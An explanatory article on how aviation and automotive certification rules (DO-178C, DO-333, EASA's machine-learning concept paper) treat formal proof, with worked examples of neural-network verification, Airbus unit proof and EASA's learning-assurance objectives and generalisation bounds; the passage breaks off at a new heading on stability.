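# Formal proof in certification standards for machine-learning components in aircraft and cars

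## What does certification ask for, and what would it mean to prove something about a neural network?

In certification, a public authority decides whether a design is safe enough to enter service. A company that wants to sell a new airliner, or put a new instrument into an existing cockpit, must first show the authority that the design meets the safety rules. Carmakers face comparable demands. For most of the history of flight, engineers designed aircraft and their instruments piece by piece. In machine learning, a training program instead adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model reproduces a large collection of examples. Those numbers, rather than written rules, determine how the model behaves. Companies now want to use such models in safety-related roles. A concept paper on machine learning from EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, includes a visual landing guidance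 system among its use cases.

Much of the evidence for a machine-learning component (one or more trained models with the data processing they need) comes from tests, which cover only the inputs tested. A formal proof shows mathematically that a stated property holds for every input in a stated range. Researchers have written programs that produce such proofs for neural networks. Whether any aviation or automotive rule demands such a proof depends partly on what counts as a demand, because the documents differ greatly in legal force, and partly on what a proof about a network would establish.

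### Who shows what to whom

In aviation, the company applying for approval must supply the evidence. Under US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, an applicant for a type certificate (the approval of a design rather than a single aircraft) must show compliance with every applicable requirement and tell the regulator how it did so. The applicant submits the design with test reports and computations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then determines for itself that the design meets the rules and that no feature makes it unsafe. These regulations neither require a mathematical proof nor rule one out.

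Standards bodies supply much of the technical detail, though they cannot approve products. RTCA in the United States, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International run committees in which industry engineers and regulators' staff agree on good practice, and ISO does similar work for cars. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA commits to helping write such standards for AI and to using them where they fit. For road vehicles, European authorities approve a vehicle type before sale, while American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards.

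### What "required" means

The top layer is law. In the European Union, it consists of the Basic Regulation, which the Parliament and the Council adopted, and the European Commission's implementing rules, which EASA's *FAQ n.19026* describes as binding in their entirety. The American counterpart is Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Many of these rules state a required result but not how to demonstrate it. For example, Section 25.1309, the general rule for systems on large aeroplanes, requires that a catastrophic failure condition be extremely improbable and not result from a single failure.

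The FAA can also write binding requirements for a single product. When the existing safety standards don't cover a novel design feature, the agency prescribes special conditions that the applicant must meet along with the general rules. The FAA could use special conditions to require a proof about a particular neural network without changing the law for everyone else.

Regulators also publish agreed means of compliance, which EASA issues as acceptable means of compliance (AMC) and the FAA as advisory circulars. Applicants do not have to follow either. According to EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Alternative Means of Compliance (AltMoC)*, authorities must presume that an organisation that follows an AMC complies with the law. An applicant who takes another route has to demonstrate compliance independently. For airborne software, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development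 Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) adds that the alternative must ensure an equivalent level of software safety and needs the agency's approval.

The American circular on the same subject, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), is also voluntary, but anyone who uses it must follow it in all applicable respects. A "must" in a circular therefore applies only to applicants who choose to use that circular. Voluntary guidance is still more binding in practice than it looks. If an AMC named formal proof as the way to satisfy a rule, an applicant could lawfully decline, but would then have to devise another argument and persuade the regulator to accept it.

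Industry standards have no legal force of their own. DO-178C, the main standard for avionics software, and DO-333, its supplement on formal methods, matter to an applicant because the American circular recognises them as part of an acceptable means of compliance. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, is also voluntary.

Concept papers, roadmaps and proposals are at the bottom. They have no legal force, but they can shape a certification years before any rule appears. EASA describes its concept paper (Issue 02, March 2024) as an aid until rules or AMC exist, not as definitive or detailed guidance. EASA may still refer to it in a project through a Certification Review Item, a document that settles a point for one approval. The FAA works with AI applicants in a similar way, through project-specific issue papers.

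When EASA released Issue 02 of its concept paper, it announced that a rulemaking task, RMT.0742, would turn the paper's guidance into generic rules and AMC. According to a conference paper by EASA (2026), the agency then published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and a Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026, which it opened to ten weeks of comment. The notice proposes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. By September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported a move toward requirements specific to each aviation domain.

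### Assurance levels, objectives and methods

The amount of evidence a component needs depends on how severe the effects of its failure could be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the advisory circular on section 25.1309, sorts failure conditions into five classes and gives an acceptable probability range for each except the mildest. In aviation practice, each class corresponds to one of five assurance levels, A to E.

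| Failure condition | Typical effect | Upper end of acceptable probability, per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | about 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ | C |
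| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | about 10⁻³ | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | none set | E |

The probabilities suit parts that break or wear out, but software faults are mistakes in the requirements, the design or the code, and they are present from the first flight. According to the FAA circular, engineers traditionally caught such mistakes by exhaustive testing and direct inspection, and this is still allowed for simple systems. For complex systems, exhaustive testing may be impossible because nobody can determine all the system's states, or impractical because there are too many tests to run. The applicant may then use development assurance, a disciplined process of writing requirements, checking them and verifying the design against them, with more rigour where a failure would be more severe. Level A therefore describes how thoroughly the developer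 looked for mistakes, and doesn't mean that anyone has measured a failure rate below one in a billion hours.

ISO 26262 has its own scale, the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). Engineers determine the level from how severe the harm could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how well a driver could control it. The letters run in the opposite order, with ASIL D the most demanding level and ASIL A the least.

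The assigned level determines which objectives apply. An objective is a result that the applicant has to demonstrate, and DO-178C distinguishes objectives from the activities that achieve them and the evidence that they have been met. Under the FAA software circular, an applicant should satisfy every objective for the assigned level and plan activities to do so. EASA's concept paper likewise distinguishes its objectives from what it calls anticipated means of compliance.

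A standard can impose an objective and list formal proof as a suitable method without requiring a proof. Suppose the objective is to "show that the output stays steady when the input changes slightly". A developer could meet it with either a formal proof or thousands of tests on noisy inputs. But if the objective covered "every input in the operating range", proof might be the only method that works, even if the standard never used the word.

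In conventional development, the FAA roadmap explains, a designer derives detailed requirements from general ones and can justify each step. In a trained neural network, the lowest-level requirements are the learned implementation itself, perhaps thousands of numbers used in basic arithmetic, and no one can trace them back to a requirement. Development assurance, which replaced exhaustive testing, relies heavily on such tracing, so it is weaker for neural networks. Formal proof is attractive partly because it works on the finished network and doesn't require an account of how the numbers came about.

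### A network as a function

Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, defines a neural network as a graph in which each node performs an operation, so that the whole graph computes a function from a list of *n* real numbers to a list of *m* real numbers. One of the book's first examples takes a single number, doubles it, adds one, and replaces a negative result by zero:

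f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1)

The constants 2 and 1 act as the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The operation max(0, ·) is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a common building block. Practical networks chain thousands or millions of such steps. Once the developer freezes the weights after training, the network is a fixed function. The FAA roadmap calls such a system learned AI and distinguishes it from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. A proof about a learning system would hold only for the version examined.

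What could one prove about such a function? Alan Turing showed in 1949 that a short program always computes the factorial of its input, and could do so because mathematics defines the factorial. Albarghouthi points out that nobody has a comparable definition of recognising a cat in a picture, and that this gap is the reason for using machine learning in the first place. Full correctness is therefore out of reach for such tasks. Narrower statements remain possible, and many of them share one form:

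for all x in region X, the output f(x) lies in set Y.

One much-studied network advises pilots on how to avoid collisions. If another aircraft approaches from the left, the network should choose a right turn. Its inputs are a few physical quantities, such as distance and angle. X can therefore be every combination of values that places the other aircraft on the left, and Y the set of outputs that select a right turn.

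A property is global when X covers every input the component may receive, and local when X is a small region around one input. For networks that process camera images, the properties are mostly local, because no one can specify the set of all images that show a runway. An engineer can specify one image and every image that differs from it by at most a small amount ε in each pixel, and require the network to give the same answer for all of them. A proof of this requirement covers only that small region, so even a thousand such proofs leave the images outside their regions unverified.

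### One property, worked by hand

Take a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and two ReLUs:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The property to settle is f ≤ 1.5 for every allowed input. Here X is the whole unit square, which makes the property global.

In tests, f outputs 1 at (1, 0) and 0.5 at (0.3, 0.8), and it does not exceed 1 at any of the 10,201 points on a grid with a spacing of 0.01. These results do not rule out a higher value between grid points. However, the formula shows that f never changes by more than the sum of the changes in its two inputs. Since every point of the square lies within 0.005 of a grid point in each direction, f cannot exceed 1.01 anywhere. This argument is a proof because it uses the formula as well as the test results.

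A computer can represent only finitely many inputs, so one could in principle test them all. The common 32-bit number format has about 1.07 billion values from 0 to 1, so two inputs in that range have roughly 1.1 × 10¹⁸ possible pairs of values. At a billion tests a second, testing every pair would take about 36 years, and a third input would multiply that time by about a billion.

Interval arithmetic is the cheapest way to reason about all inputs at once. It replaces each number by a range and pushes the ranges through the network:

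- x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and so does x₂ − x₁.
- Each ReLU cuts off the negative part, which leaves a range from 0 to 1.
- The sum of the two lies between 0 and 2.

The bound f ≤ 2 is true, but it is too loose to establish whether f ≤ 1.5. The method does not account for the link between the two ReLUs. The sum could reach 2 only if x₁ exceeded x₂ by 1 while x₂ exceeded x₁ by 1, which is impossible.

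Splitting the square into two cases restores the link. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the first ReLU passes x₁ − x₂ through and the second gives 0, so f = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. Where x₁ < x₂, the first ReLU gives 0 and the second passes x₂ − x₁ through, so f = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so f ≤ 1 on the whole square, and the property holds with a margin.

A verifier is a program that carries out this kind of reasoning. It is sound if it never calls a false property proved, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete. In the example, it cannot decide either f ≤ 1.5, which is true, or f ≤ 0.9, which is false. Case splitting is sound and complete for ReLU networks, since the function is linear within each case and standard methods find its exact maximum. For f ≤ 0.9, it would produce the counterexample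 (1, 0). A tool that tried ten thousand random inputs and then declared the property proved would always give an answer, but it would be unsound. Unsoundness is much worse for certification than incompleteness, because a false "proved" could put a faulty component into service, while an undecided answer delays the applicant.

Complete verification can require a lot of computation. Each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, so a network with *n* of them has up to 2ⁿ combinations to consider. In the example, one split settled both ReLUs because their inputs are exact opposites. With 30 independent ReLUs there can be more than a billion cases, and with 300, still a small network, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Practical verifiers discard combinations that cannot occur and skip any ReLU whose state is already certain. This often removes most of the work, but it isn't guaranteed to. Opponents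 of mandatory proof emphasize this growth in the number of cases.

This problem is less severe for small regions. If each input varies by at most 0.05 around the point (0.8, 0.2), x₁ − x₂ stays between 0.5 and 0.7, so the first ReLU is always on and the second always off. Plain interval arithmetic then gives the exact range of f without splitting. The same verifier can therefore quickly decide whether a local property of a network holds, but run out of time on a global one.

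## What can a formal proof replace when ordinary avionics software is certified?

Avionics companies can already submit mathematical proofs as certification evidence. DO-333, a supplement to the software standard DO-178C, has governed their use since 2011, and Airbus had been replacing some of its software tests with proofs for almost a decade before that. Both standards deal with code that people write piece by piece from requirements. Several of their terms make little sense for a neural network whose parameters are learned in training.

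### How DO-178C builds confidence

A developer who follows DO-178C works through four stages. High-level requirements state what the software must do. Low-level requirements and a software architecture describe the solution in enough detail for a programmer to write the source code. A compiler then translates the source code into executable object code, which runs on the aircraft's computer.

In *Formalise to automate*, Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues at Airbus publish the low-level requirements for a real routine that checks on data transfers. The hardware keeps a status register, a row of 32 bits. One bit is on while a transfer is running, and another comes on after an error. The routine must read the register exactly once and then return one of three codes:

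- "busy" if the busy bit is on
- "error" if the busy bit is off and the error bit is on
- "OK" if both bits are off

The C code for this is a short chain of "if" and "else".

Developers verify each stage by review, analysis or test. Much of the review work concerns traceability, which means that every requirement must be linked to the code that implements it, and every piece of code to a requirement. DO-178C calls code without such a link extraneous, and the developer must show that the software contains none.

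Developers derive tests from the requirements, not from the code. The tests cover normal inputs and abnormal ones, which DO-178C calls robustness cases. The developer then measures requirements-based coverage, which shows whether every requirement has a test, and structural coverage, which shows how much of the code the tests exercised. If a tester forgot the error case in the Airbus routine, the line that returns "error" would never run, and the coverage report would flag it. An unexecuted line means that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the line should not be there.

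The required structural coverage depends on the assurance level. At level C the tests must run every statement, and at level B they must also take every decision both ways. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Level D has no structural coverage objective.

This approach has a good safety record, but verification is expensive. In *Testing or Formal Verification*, Moy and Ledinot (2013) knew of no deaths attributed to software that failed to implement its requirements since the previous version of the standard, DO-178B, came out in 1992. They also reported that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on all other development. At Airbus, Brahmi and colleagues put verification at about 70% of development cost and rising.

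A proof can show that the status routine ignores the other 30 bits of the register, which has about 4.3 billion possible values. Three tests can't show this, even if they achieve full coverage by running every line of the routine.

### The conditions a method has to meet

DO-178B mentioned formal methods only briefly, as a possible alternative. RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (DO-333, 2011) explains in 118 pages how the standard's objectives change when a developer uses formal methods.

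Formal methods are optional at every assurance level, including A, and a developer who doesn't plan to verify anything by formal analysis can ignore the supplement. Developers who do use formal analysis can rely on proof for a few objectives or make it the main source of evidence for many.

Brown, Delseny and colleagues, who helped draft the supplement, explained its reasoning in May 2010 in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*. They define a formal method as a formal analysis of a formal model. The analysis can take three forms. In deductive methods, an engineer and a theorem-proving tool build a mathematical argument from the code to the property. In model checking, a program explores every possible behaviour of the model and reports a counterexample if it finds one. In abstract interpretation, a program replaces exact values with safe approximations, much as interval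 arithmetic does for a network. To earn certification credit, the method must meet three conditions.

Every notation in the analysis needs to be unambiguous, with a precise, mathematically defined syntax and meaning. For example, "If the busy bit is 0 and the error bit is 1, the result is the error code" meets this condition, but "The routine shall report errors promptly" does not.

The developer must justify that the method is sound, in the same sense as for a verifier. Brown and colleagues note that some formal methods are unsound, and this condition excludes them. The method need not be complete. If a sound tool can't resolve a hard property, the developer gets no credit for that property and goes back to testing it.

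The developer has to state and justify every assumption a proof relies on. A proof about a controller might assume, for example, that a sensor never reports more than 500 knots, or that the processor rounds numbers in a certain way. This requirement matters more for proof than for testing, because a test on the real computer includes many of these facts automatically and a proof includes them only if someone writes them down.

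The developer must also qualify the proof tool, for which a companion document, DO-330, gives the rules.

### What a proof can replace

For requirements, architecture and source code, DO-178C already accepts analysis, so DO-333 can leave those objectives as they are and treat proof as another kind of analysis. People still have work to do around it:

| What the developer has to check | What formal methods contribute | What people still do |
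|---|---|---|
| Each stage complies with the one before | A proof that, for example, the code satisfies its requirement | Review "derived" requirements, which designers added themselves, for correctness and purpose |
| Requirements do not conflict | An automatic search for contradictions | Resolve contradictions before any further analysis |
| Each requirement is verifiable | Success in writing it in the formal notation | Check that the formal version keeps the original intent |
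| The design suits the target computer | A comparison with a formal description of that computer | Justify the description |
| Documents follow the project's standards | Automatic syntax checks | Review the rules that no tool can check |

The check on intent matters because a tool can correctly prove the wrong statement. The draft guidance therefore requires a reviewer to confirm that the formal statement is a conservative version of the informal requirement. Brown and colleagues warn that this may be difficult when the gap between the two is wide.

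Executable code was the hardest part to write guidance for, because DO-178B allowed only testing there. The drafters decided that proof could replace tests for some properties, such as the longest time a task can take and the most memory its stack can use, for which tests measure only the worst case that occurred. Proof could also show that the code complies with its high-level or low-level requirements. It is especially useful for requirements containing "always" or "never", which no finite set of tests can generally establish. Replacing all tests was not an option in 2010, and the drafters wrote that testing would always remain mandatory.

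### What stands in for structural coverage

Structural coverage measures what happened when the code ran. A proof doesn't run the code, so a coverage figure would be meaningless, but the problems that coverage exposes could still be present. DO-333 replaces structural coverage with four activities, which Moy and Ledinot label cover, complete, dataflow and extraneous.

*Cover* means showing that the proof settles each requirement for all inputs. A proof does this by its nature if its assumptions hold, so most of the work is verifying those assumptions.

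A set of requirements is *complete* if none is missing. It must specify an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output. The status routine passes because its three cases don't overlap and together cover every combination of the two bits. If the "OK" case were missing, the remaining requirements could all still be proved, but the routine could return anything after a successful transfer. Tools can check for gaps and overlaps, but Moy and Ledinot point out that no formal method can detect every missing requirement, so a manual review is also needed. According to the 2010 draft, a developer who can't demonstrate completeness must use structural coverage instead.

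*Dataflow* means showing that the outputs depend only on the inputs they should. If the status routine's result wrongly depended on the time of day, this check would reveal it.

*Extraneous* means finding code that serves no requirement, including dead code that can never run. DO-333 assigns this search to review or non-formal analysis. Moy and Ledinot explain that formal analysis is excluded because a practical tool would inevitably miss some of this code and so be unsound.

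### From source code to the aircraft

Most proofs concern source code, but the aircraft runs the compiler's output. A compiler bug could break a property proved in the source. DO-333 therefore adds an objective, which ordinary testing doesn't need, to show that the property still holds in the compiled code.

Developers can check that the object code matches the source code by tracing one to the other, using compiler settings that keep the program's structure recognisable. They can also qualify the compiler itself, but this takes so much effort that few do it. By 2018 Airbus had a third option, a C compiler that had been mathematically proved correct. Brahmi and colleagues write that this compiler lets Airbus skip the source-to-object traceability analysis that level A usually requires.

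Some tests are still needed however much of the software is formally proved. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues give two reasons in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*. First, DO-178 requires developers to check that the software and hardware work together, which means running the real program on the real computer. Second, a new aircraft often has new computers, and the large software test campaigns also reveal faults in the hardware. If a company replaced too many of those tests with proofs, it would find the hardware faults later.

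### Proof in use at Airbus, Dassault and NASA

Airbus began to transfer proof tools from research to its avionics teams in 2001 and started using unit proof in 2002. Unit proof replaces unit testing, in which engineers test each function of a program against its low-level requirements. During detailed design, an engineer writes those requirements as a contract in formal logic. The contract has a precondition, which must be true when the function starts, and a postcondition, which must be true when it ends. A programmer then writes the function in C, and a tool tries to prove that the code fulfils the contract. The tool proved one function, a status routine, automatically.

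Airbus first used unit proof on critical software for the A380, and later on parts of the A400M and A350 software. In *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software*, Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris describe how the company deliberately kept the change small, altering only the design phase and unit verification. DO-333 did not yet exist, so Airbus had to negotiate unit proof with the authorities as an alternative method of compliance. The main issue was coverage. According to Souyris and colleagues, Airbus argued that its set of proved properties was complete, and supported this claim with further proofs and reviews. This argument closely resembles the one later included in DO-333.

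In the newer process, from 2018, engineers either prove a function or test it to the applicable coverage criterion, and a file records which method they used. On the first two projects, both of medium size, Brahmi and colleagues found that about 90% of the code was suitable for unit proof and that about 90% of the proofs ran automatically once an engineer had stated what each loop preserves. They expected to halve the cost of design and unit verification, but this was a forecast, since Airbus had no firm productivity measurements yet. The company had aimed for a 75% cut and had not reached it.

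Since 2004, a group at Dassault Aviation has used proof experimentally to show that abnormal inputs can't violate the assumptions inside the flight-control software of the company's Falcon business jets. The code comes in units of roughly 50,000 lines. There are a few hundred assumptions, and about 90% of them only require a value to stay within an interval. Abstract interpretation proves about 85% of the assumptions, and theorem provers handle the rest.

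The setup takes an expert about a month, which is about as long as engineers needed to do the checks by hand for each release. It therefore saves no time on the first release, but saves about a person-month on each later one. At Dassault, the proofs replaced human analysis. Its engineers had never tested for these violations because they judged such tests costly and inconclusive, so Dassault is a weaker example of proof replacing tests.

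In 2012 NASA commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to show other companies how to use the new supplement. In *Formal methods case studies for DO-333*, Cofer and Miller (2014) applied theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to a two-channel flight guidance system. Each method has its own case study, which sets out the evidence it could supply for DO-178C's verification objectives. Cofer and Miller present the work as an illustration, not a complete certification, so it shows how to prepare the evidence but not whether authorities would accept it. Authorities have accepted such evidence in the Airbus programmes.

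Even at Airbus, proof has mostly covered small pieces of software. In 2009 Souyris and colleagues knew of no affordable industrial technique for proving that a whole avionics program meets its functional requirements, and Airbus proved such requirements one function at a time. Tools could analyse whole programs for generic faults such as overflows and division by zero, and one of them, Astrée, handled 500,000 lines. In 2018 Brahmi and colleagues still considered a completely formal development impractical for most avionics software.

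### What carries over to a neural network

SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988, 2021) reviews the current software, hardware and system standards and assesses whether they are compatible with typical machine-learning development. EUROCAE published the same analysis as ER-022 and describes its purpose as finding out how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used". The conclusion, reported in Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, was that the standards are inadequate for AI in safety-critical systems and that the industry needs new means of compliance.

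Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, summarise the concerns behind this conclusion. Training data takes over part of the role of requirements, so gaps in the data can become faults in the product. Unintended behaviour is harder to predict and detect. Designers may be unable to explain what the model does, and its statistical error has to fit into systems that engineers otherwise treat as deterministic. These concerns affect some DO-178C objectives more than others and leave some unaffected.

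The inference code, the program that runs a trained network, is ordinary software. It reads numbers from a table, multiplies, adds and applies simple functions such as the ReLU. An engineer can write requirements for it, trace them to the code, test it, and use the same methods as Airbus to prove properties such as the absence of overflows or a limit on running time. Bezzecchi and colleagues confirm that DO-178C applies unchanged to this part.

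Learned weights are difficult to certify because nobody can trace them back to a requirement. Current assurance processes require such a trace, as well as explicitly specified behaviour, according to *Final Report AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), a study by aerospace companies with the FAA and NASA. The joint SAE–EUROCAE committee still listed this gap in its 2025 presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324*.

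A developer could try to get around this by declaring the weights to be the low-level requirements. A requirement would then read "multiply the inputs by these 40,000 numbers and add up the results", and unit proof could show that the code does exactly that. This would satisfy the trace from code to low-level requirement, but the proof would be just as valid for a badly trained network, because it doesn't show that those numbers meet the high-level requirement. Unit proof has the longest industrial record of any form of proof, but it is of little help here because it works on small pieces that each have a purpose, and a single neuron has no stated purpose.

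**Structural coverage.** Bezzecchi and colleagues note that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test case can give 100% coverage. The small network worked through earlier shows how little that means:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The network's code contains one decision, the ReLU's check for whether its input is positive. A single test at (0.3, 0.8) sends −0.5 through the first ReLU and 0.5 through the second. The test therefore exercises both outcomes of the decision and runs every statement, which satisfies even the level A coverage criterion.

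If training had left a weight of 2 where it should be 1, the first term would be ReLU(2x₁ − x₂). The same test would still reach full coverage and give the correct output, 0.5. At (1, 0), however, the faulty network would output 2, which violates the property f ≤ 1.5. In conventional code, a hidden fault like this often sits in a branch that no test has entered, and the coverage report shows the engineer which branch that is. A network's weights are stored as data, so a wrong weight can remain undetected even when the report shows that every branch has been tested.

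DO-333's conditions on a formal method are less of an obstacle. A frozen network is already a precisely defined mathematical function, unlike most software requirements, and sound verifiers exist. A developer would have to justify the assumptions, especially the range of inputs, but that is familiar work. So if a high-level requirement is stated exactly, such as "choose a right turn whenever the other aircraft is on the left", a proof about the whole network could in principle serve as evidence that the network complies.

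Difficulties begin when the developer has to show that the proved properties are enough. Of the four substitutes for coverage, *cover* still works, because a proof settles its property for every input in the stated range. *Complete* requires a specified output for every input condition. This is feasible for a network that imitates an existing algorithm, because the algorithm supplies the right answer everywhere, but not for a network that finds runways in camera images, which has no such reference. A developer who can't show completeness has to fall back on structural coverage, which a single test is enough to achieve for a network.

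Checking *dataflow* also reveals little about a neural network. In a typical network every output depends on every input, so a runway detector that had learned to rely on the clouds would have the same data flow as one that relied on the runway markings. Similarly, reviewers looking for *extraneous* code can confirm that the inference code contains nothing superfluous, but they can't find a network's unintended behaviour this way because no separate lines of code produce it.

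Developers of ordinary avionics software have to show that a property proved for the source code still holds after compilation. A neural network goes through another translation before that. Engineers train it on powerful computers, in languages that may be unsuitable for an aircraft, and then convert it for a much smaller processor. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the differences between the two environments can introduce subtle discrepancies. They add that checking individual software or hardware items can't establish whether the installed network still matches the trained one, so engineers have to assess this after integration. Tests on the target hardware are therefore at least as necessary as they are for ordinary software.

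How much this matters depends on the assurance level. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) examines whether a level D system with machine learning could gain approval under the existing standards, without waiting years for a new one. Level D is a sensible place to try because DO-178C requires neither structural coverage nor a trace from source code to low-level requirements at that level. Both are objectives at levels C, B and A.

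## What does EASA ask applicants to show, and where does it mention formal methods?

Structural coverage and tracing reveal little about learned weights, so a European applicant needs another source of confidence. EASA proposes learning assurance for this purpose in Issue 02 of its concept paper, which covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. None of the paper's objectives for the trained model mentions formal proof, though one objective, on stability, comes close to requiring it. EASA does mention formal methods in its guidance on how to meet some of the objectives.

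### Learning assurance

EASA defines learning assurance as the planned actions that show, at an adequate level of confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component should meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and generalise, meaning that it keeps performing on new data. The evidence comes from the data, the training and the behaviour of the finished model, whereas development assurance relies on tracing each requirement down to the code.

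The developer first describes the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions and input ranges the component has to handle. Engineers collect data in line with the ODD and divide them into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to compare candidate models, and hold back the test set until they have chosen one. They then freeze the weights, verify the trained model, convert it into a form the aircraft's computer can run, and verify the converted version. EASA doesn't currently accept models that keep learning in service.

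Each step has one or more numbered objectives, such as LM-04 (LM stands for learning management). EASA adds an anticipated means of compliance to most of them. Under LM-02, the applicant must write down how it will measure the model's stability and robustness and what levels it will accept. EASA gives no figures, because acceptable levels generally depend on the use, and it leaves the choice of tools to the applicant. For this reason, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) describes how to achieve the objectives as an open question.

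These are the objectives that bear most directly on the trained model:

| Objective | What the applicant should do | Evidence EASA anticipates |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | Provide quantifiable generalisation bounds | Statistical learning theory, or bounds from a large separate test set |
| LM-09 | Evaluate performance on the test set | Measured results, which feed into the safety assessment |
| LM-10 | Verify the model against its requirements | Tests derived from the requirements, with an analysis of their coverage |
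| LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the learning algorithm | The effect of changes in the training data, starting values or settings |
| LM-12 | Verify the stability of the trained model over the whole ODD | Verification cases with input disturbances such as sensor noise |
| LM-13 | Verify robustness in adverse conditions | Test cases, with formal methods as a "promising" addition |
| LM-14 | Verify the bounds given under LM-04 | Results on the test set |

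An applicant that buys a ready-made model can rely on the supplier's documentation for LM-04 and LM-11 if that documentation is good enough, but it still has to verify stability and robustness itself.

### Tests on the trained model

LM-09 and LM-10 both involve tests, but LM-10 ties them to the component's individual requirements. Suppose a network finds runways in camera images. Under LM-09, the applicant might report that it finds the runway in 99% of the test images. This average could hide a weakness at long range if most of the images show nearby runways. If the component is required to work from five kilometres away, LM-10 calls for test cases at that distance, whatever the average score.

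For a safety-related application, the test set must not share any data point with the training and validation sets. EASA prefers that applicants collect it from real operations and add synthetic data where appropriate, for example at the limits of the flight envelope. If engineers change the data or the training after a failed test, the old test set may no longer count as independent, and they may have to build a new one. If they reused the old one, they could keep adjusting the model until it happened to do well on those examples.

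EASA makes an exception for surrogate models, which are networks that approximate an existing high-fidelity model, by allowing all their test data to come from that model. Because the existing model provides a reference answer for every input, surrogate models are also good candidates for formal proof.

Under LM-16, the applicant confirms that verification is complete, which includes evaluating performance with "a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". Testers commonly meet this kind of criterion by dividing each parameter into bands and making sure that every two bands of different parameters occur together in at least one test. Six parameters, such as distance, height and visibility, with five bands each give 15,625 possible combinations but only 375 pairs of bands, which 25 well-chosen test conditions can cover.

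Any three of the parameters have 125 combinations of bands, so 25 test conditions leave at least 100 of them untested. A detector that failed only at long range, on a wet runway and in low sun could pass every test. An applicant can run many more tests than the minimum, but covering an ODD in this sense is much weaker than checking every input in it.

### Generalisation bounds

LM-04 is the most mathematical of the objectives. It concerns the difference between a model's average error on the data from its development, E_in, and its expected average error in operation, E_out. The difference is the generalisation gap:

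G = |E_out − E_in|

Nobody can measure E_out before the component enters service. Statistical learning theory can still limit the gap, because a large random sample usually resembles the source it came from. "Usually" is part of the mathematics. A developer could be unlucky and draw a misleading training set, so the guarantee has the form

P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

Here ε is the largest gap the developer will tolerate, and δ is the probability of drawing a data set so misleading that the guarantee fails.

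The bound tightens with more data and loosens with a more flexible type of model. One measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that a family of models can sort into two groups in every possible way. For straight lines on a flat surface, the dimension is three. A line can separate the three corners of a triangle in any way, but no line can separate one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other pair. A family with a huge VC dimension can fit almost any labels, including wrong ones, so a good fit to the training data is weaker evidence that the model will perform well on new data.

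EASA gives this bound, in which d is the VC dimension and n the number of training samples:

G < √( (d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

Take a dimension of 10,000, one million training samples and δ = 10⁻⁶:

- d · ln(2n/d) = 10,000 × ln 200 ≈ 52,983
- ln(1/δ) = ln 1,000,000 ≈ 14
- G < √(52,997 / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.23

If the model makes errors on 1% of its training samples, the bound guarantees only that it will make errors on less than about 24% of new ones, which is too weak for any applicant's safety argument. Accepting a larger δ hardly helps, because its term contributes only 14 to a total of nearly 53,000. Adding data narrows the gap between the two error rates slowly, and the developer would need about 1.2 billion samples to bring it down to 0.01. With a dimension of one million and the original million samples, the bound on the gap rises to 0.83.

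EASA reaches the same conclusion in the concept paper, citing earlier work with the company Daedalean. For large models such as neural networks, the bounds are often too loose unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of training data. EASA doesn't rule out sharper bounds in future and mentions model compression, which reduces a network's complexity, as one way to get them. Until then, it points applicants to bounds from the testing phase. These don't depend on the model's complexity, because the test examples weren't used to train it, but they require a large test set in addition to the training data.

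A generalisation bound is a theorem, but it limits an average rather than the error on each input. A runway detector could have a generalisation gap of exactly zero and still fail on every image of one particular runway, if that runway was equally rare in development and in operation. The bound also holds only if operational data come from the same source as the training data, so it would not apply if the airline started flying to snowy airports that the data set left out. An exhaustive proof covers every input in its stated set, however rare, but does not show how often the model errs elsewhere, so neither kind of evidence can replace the other.

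### Stability over the whole operating domain

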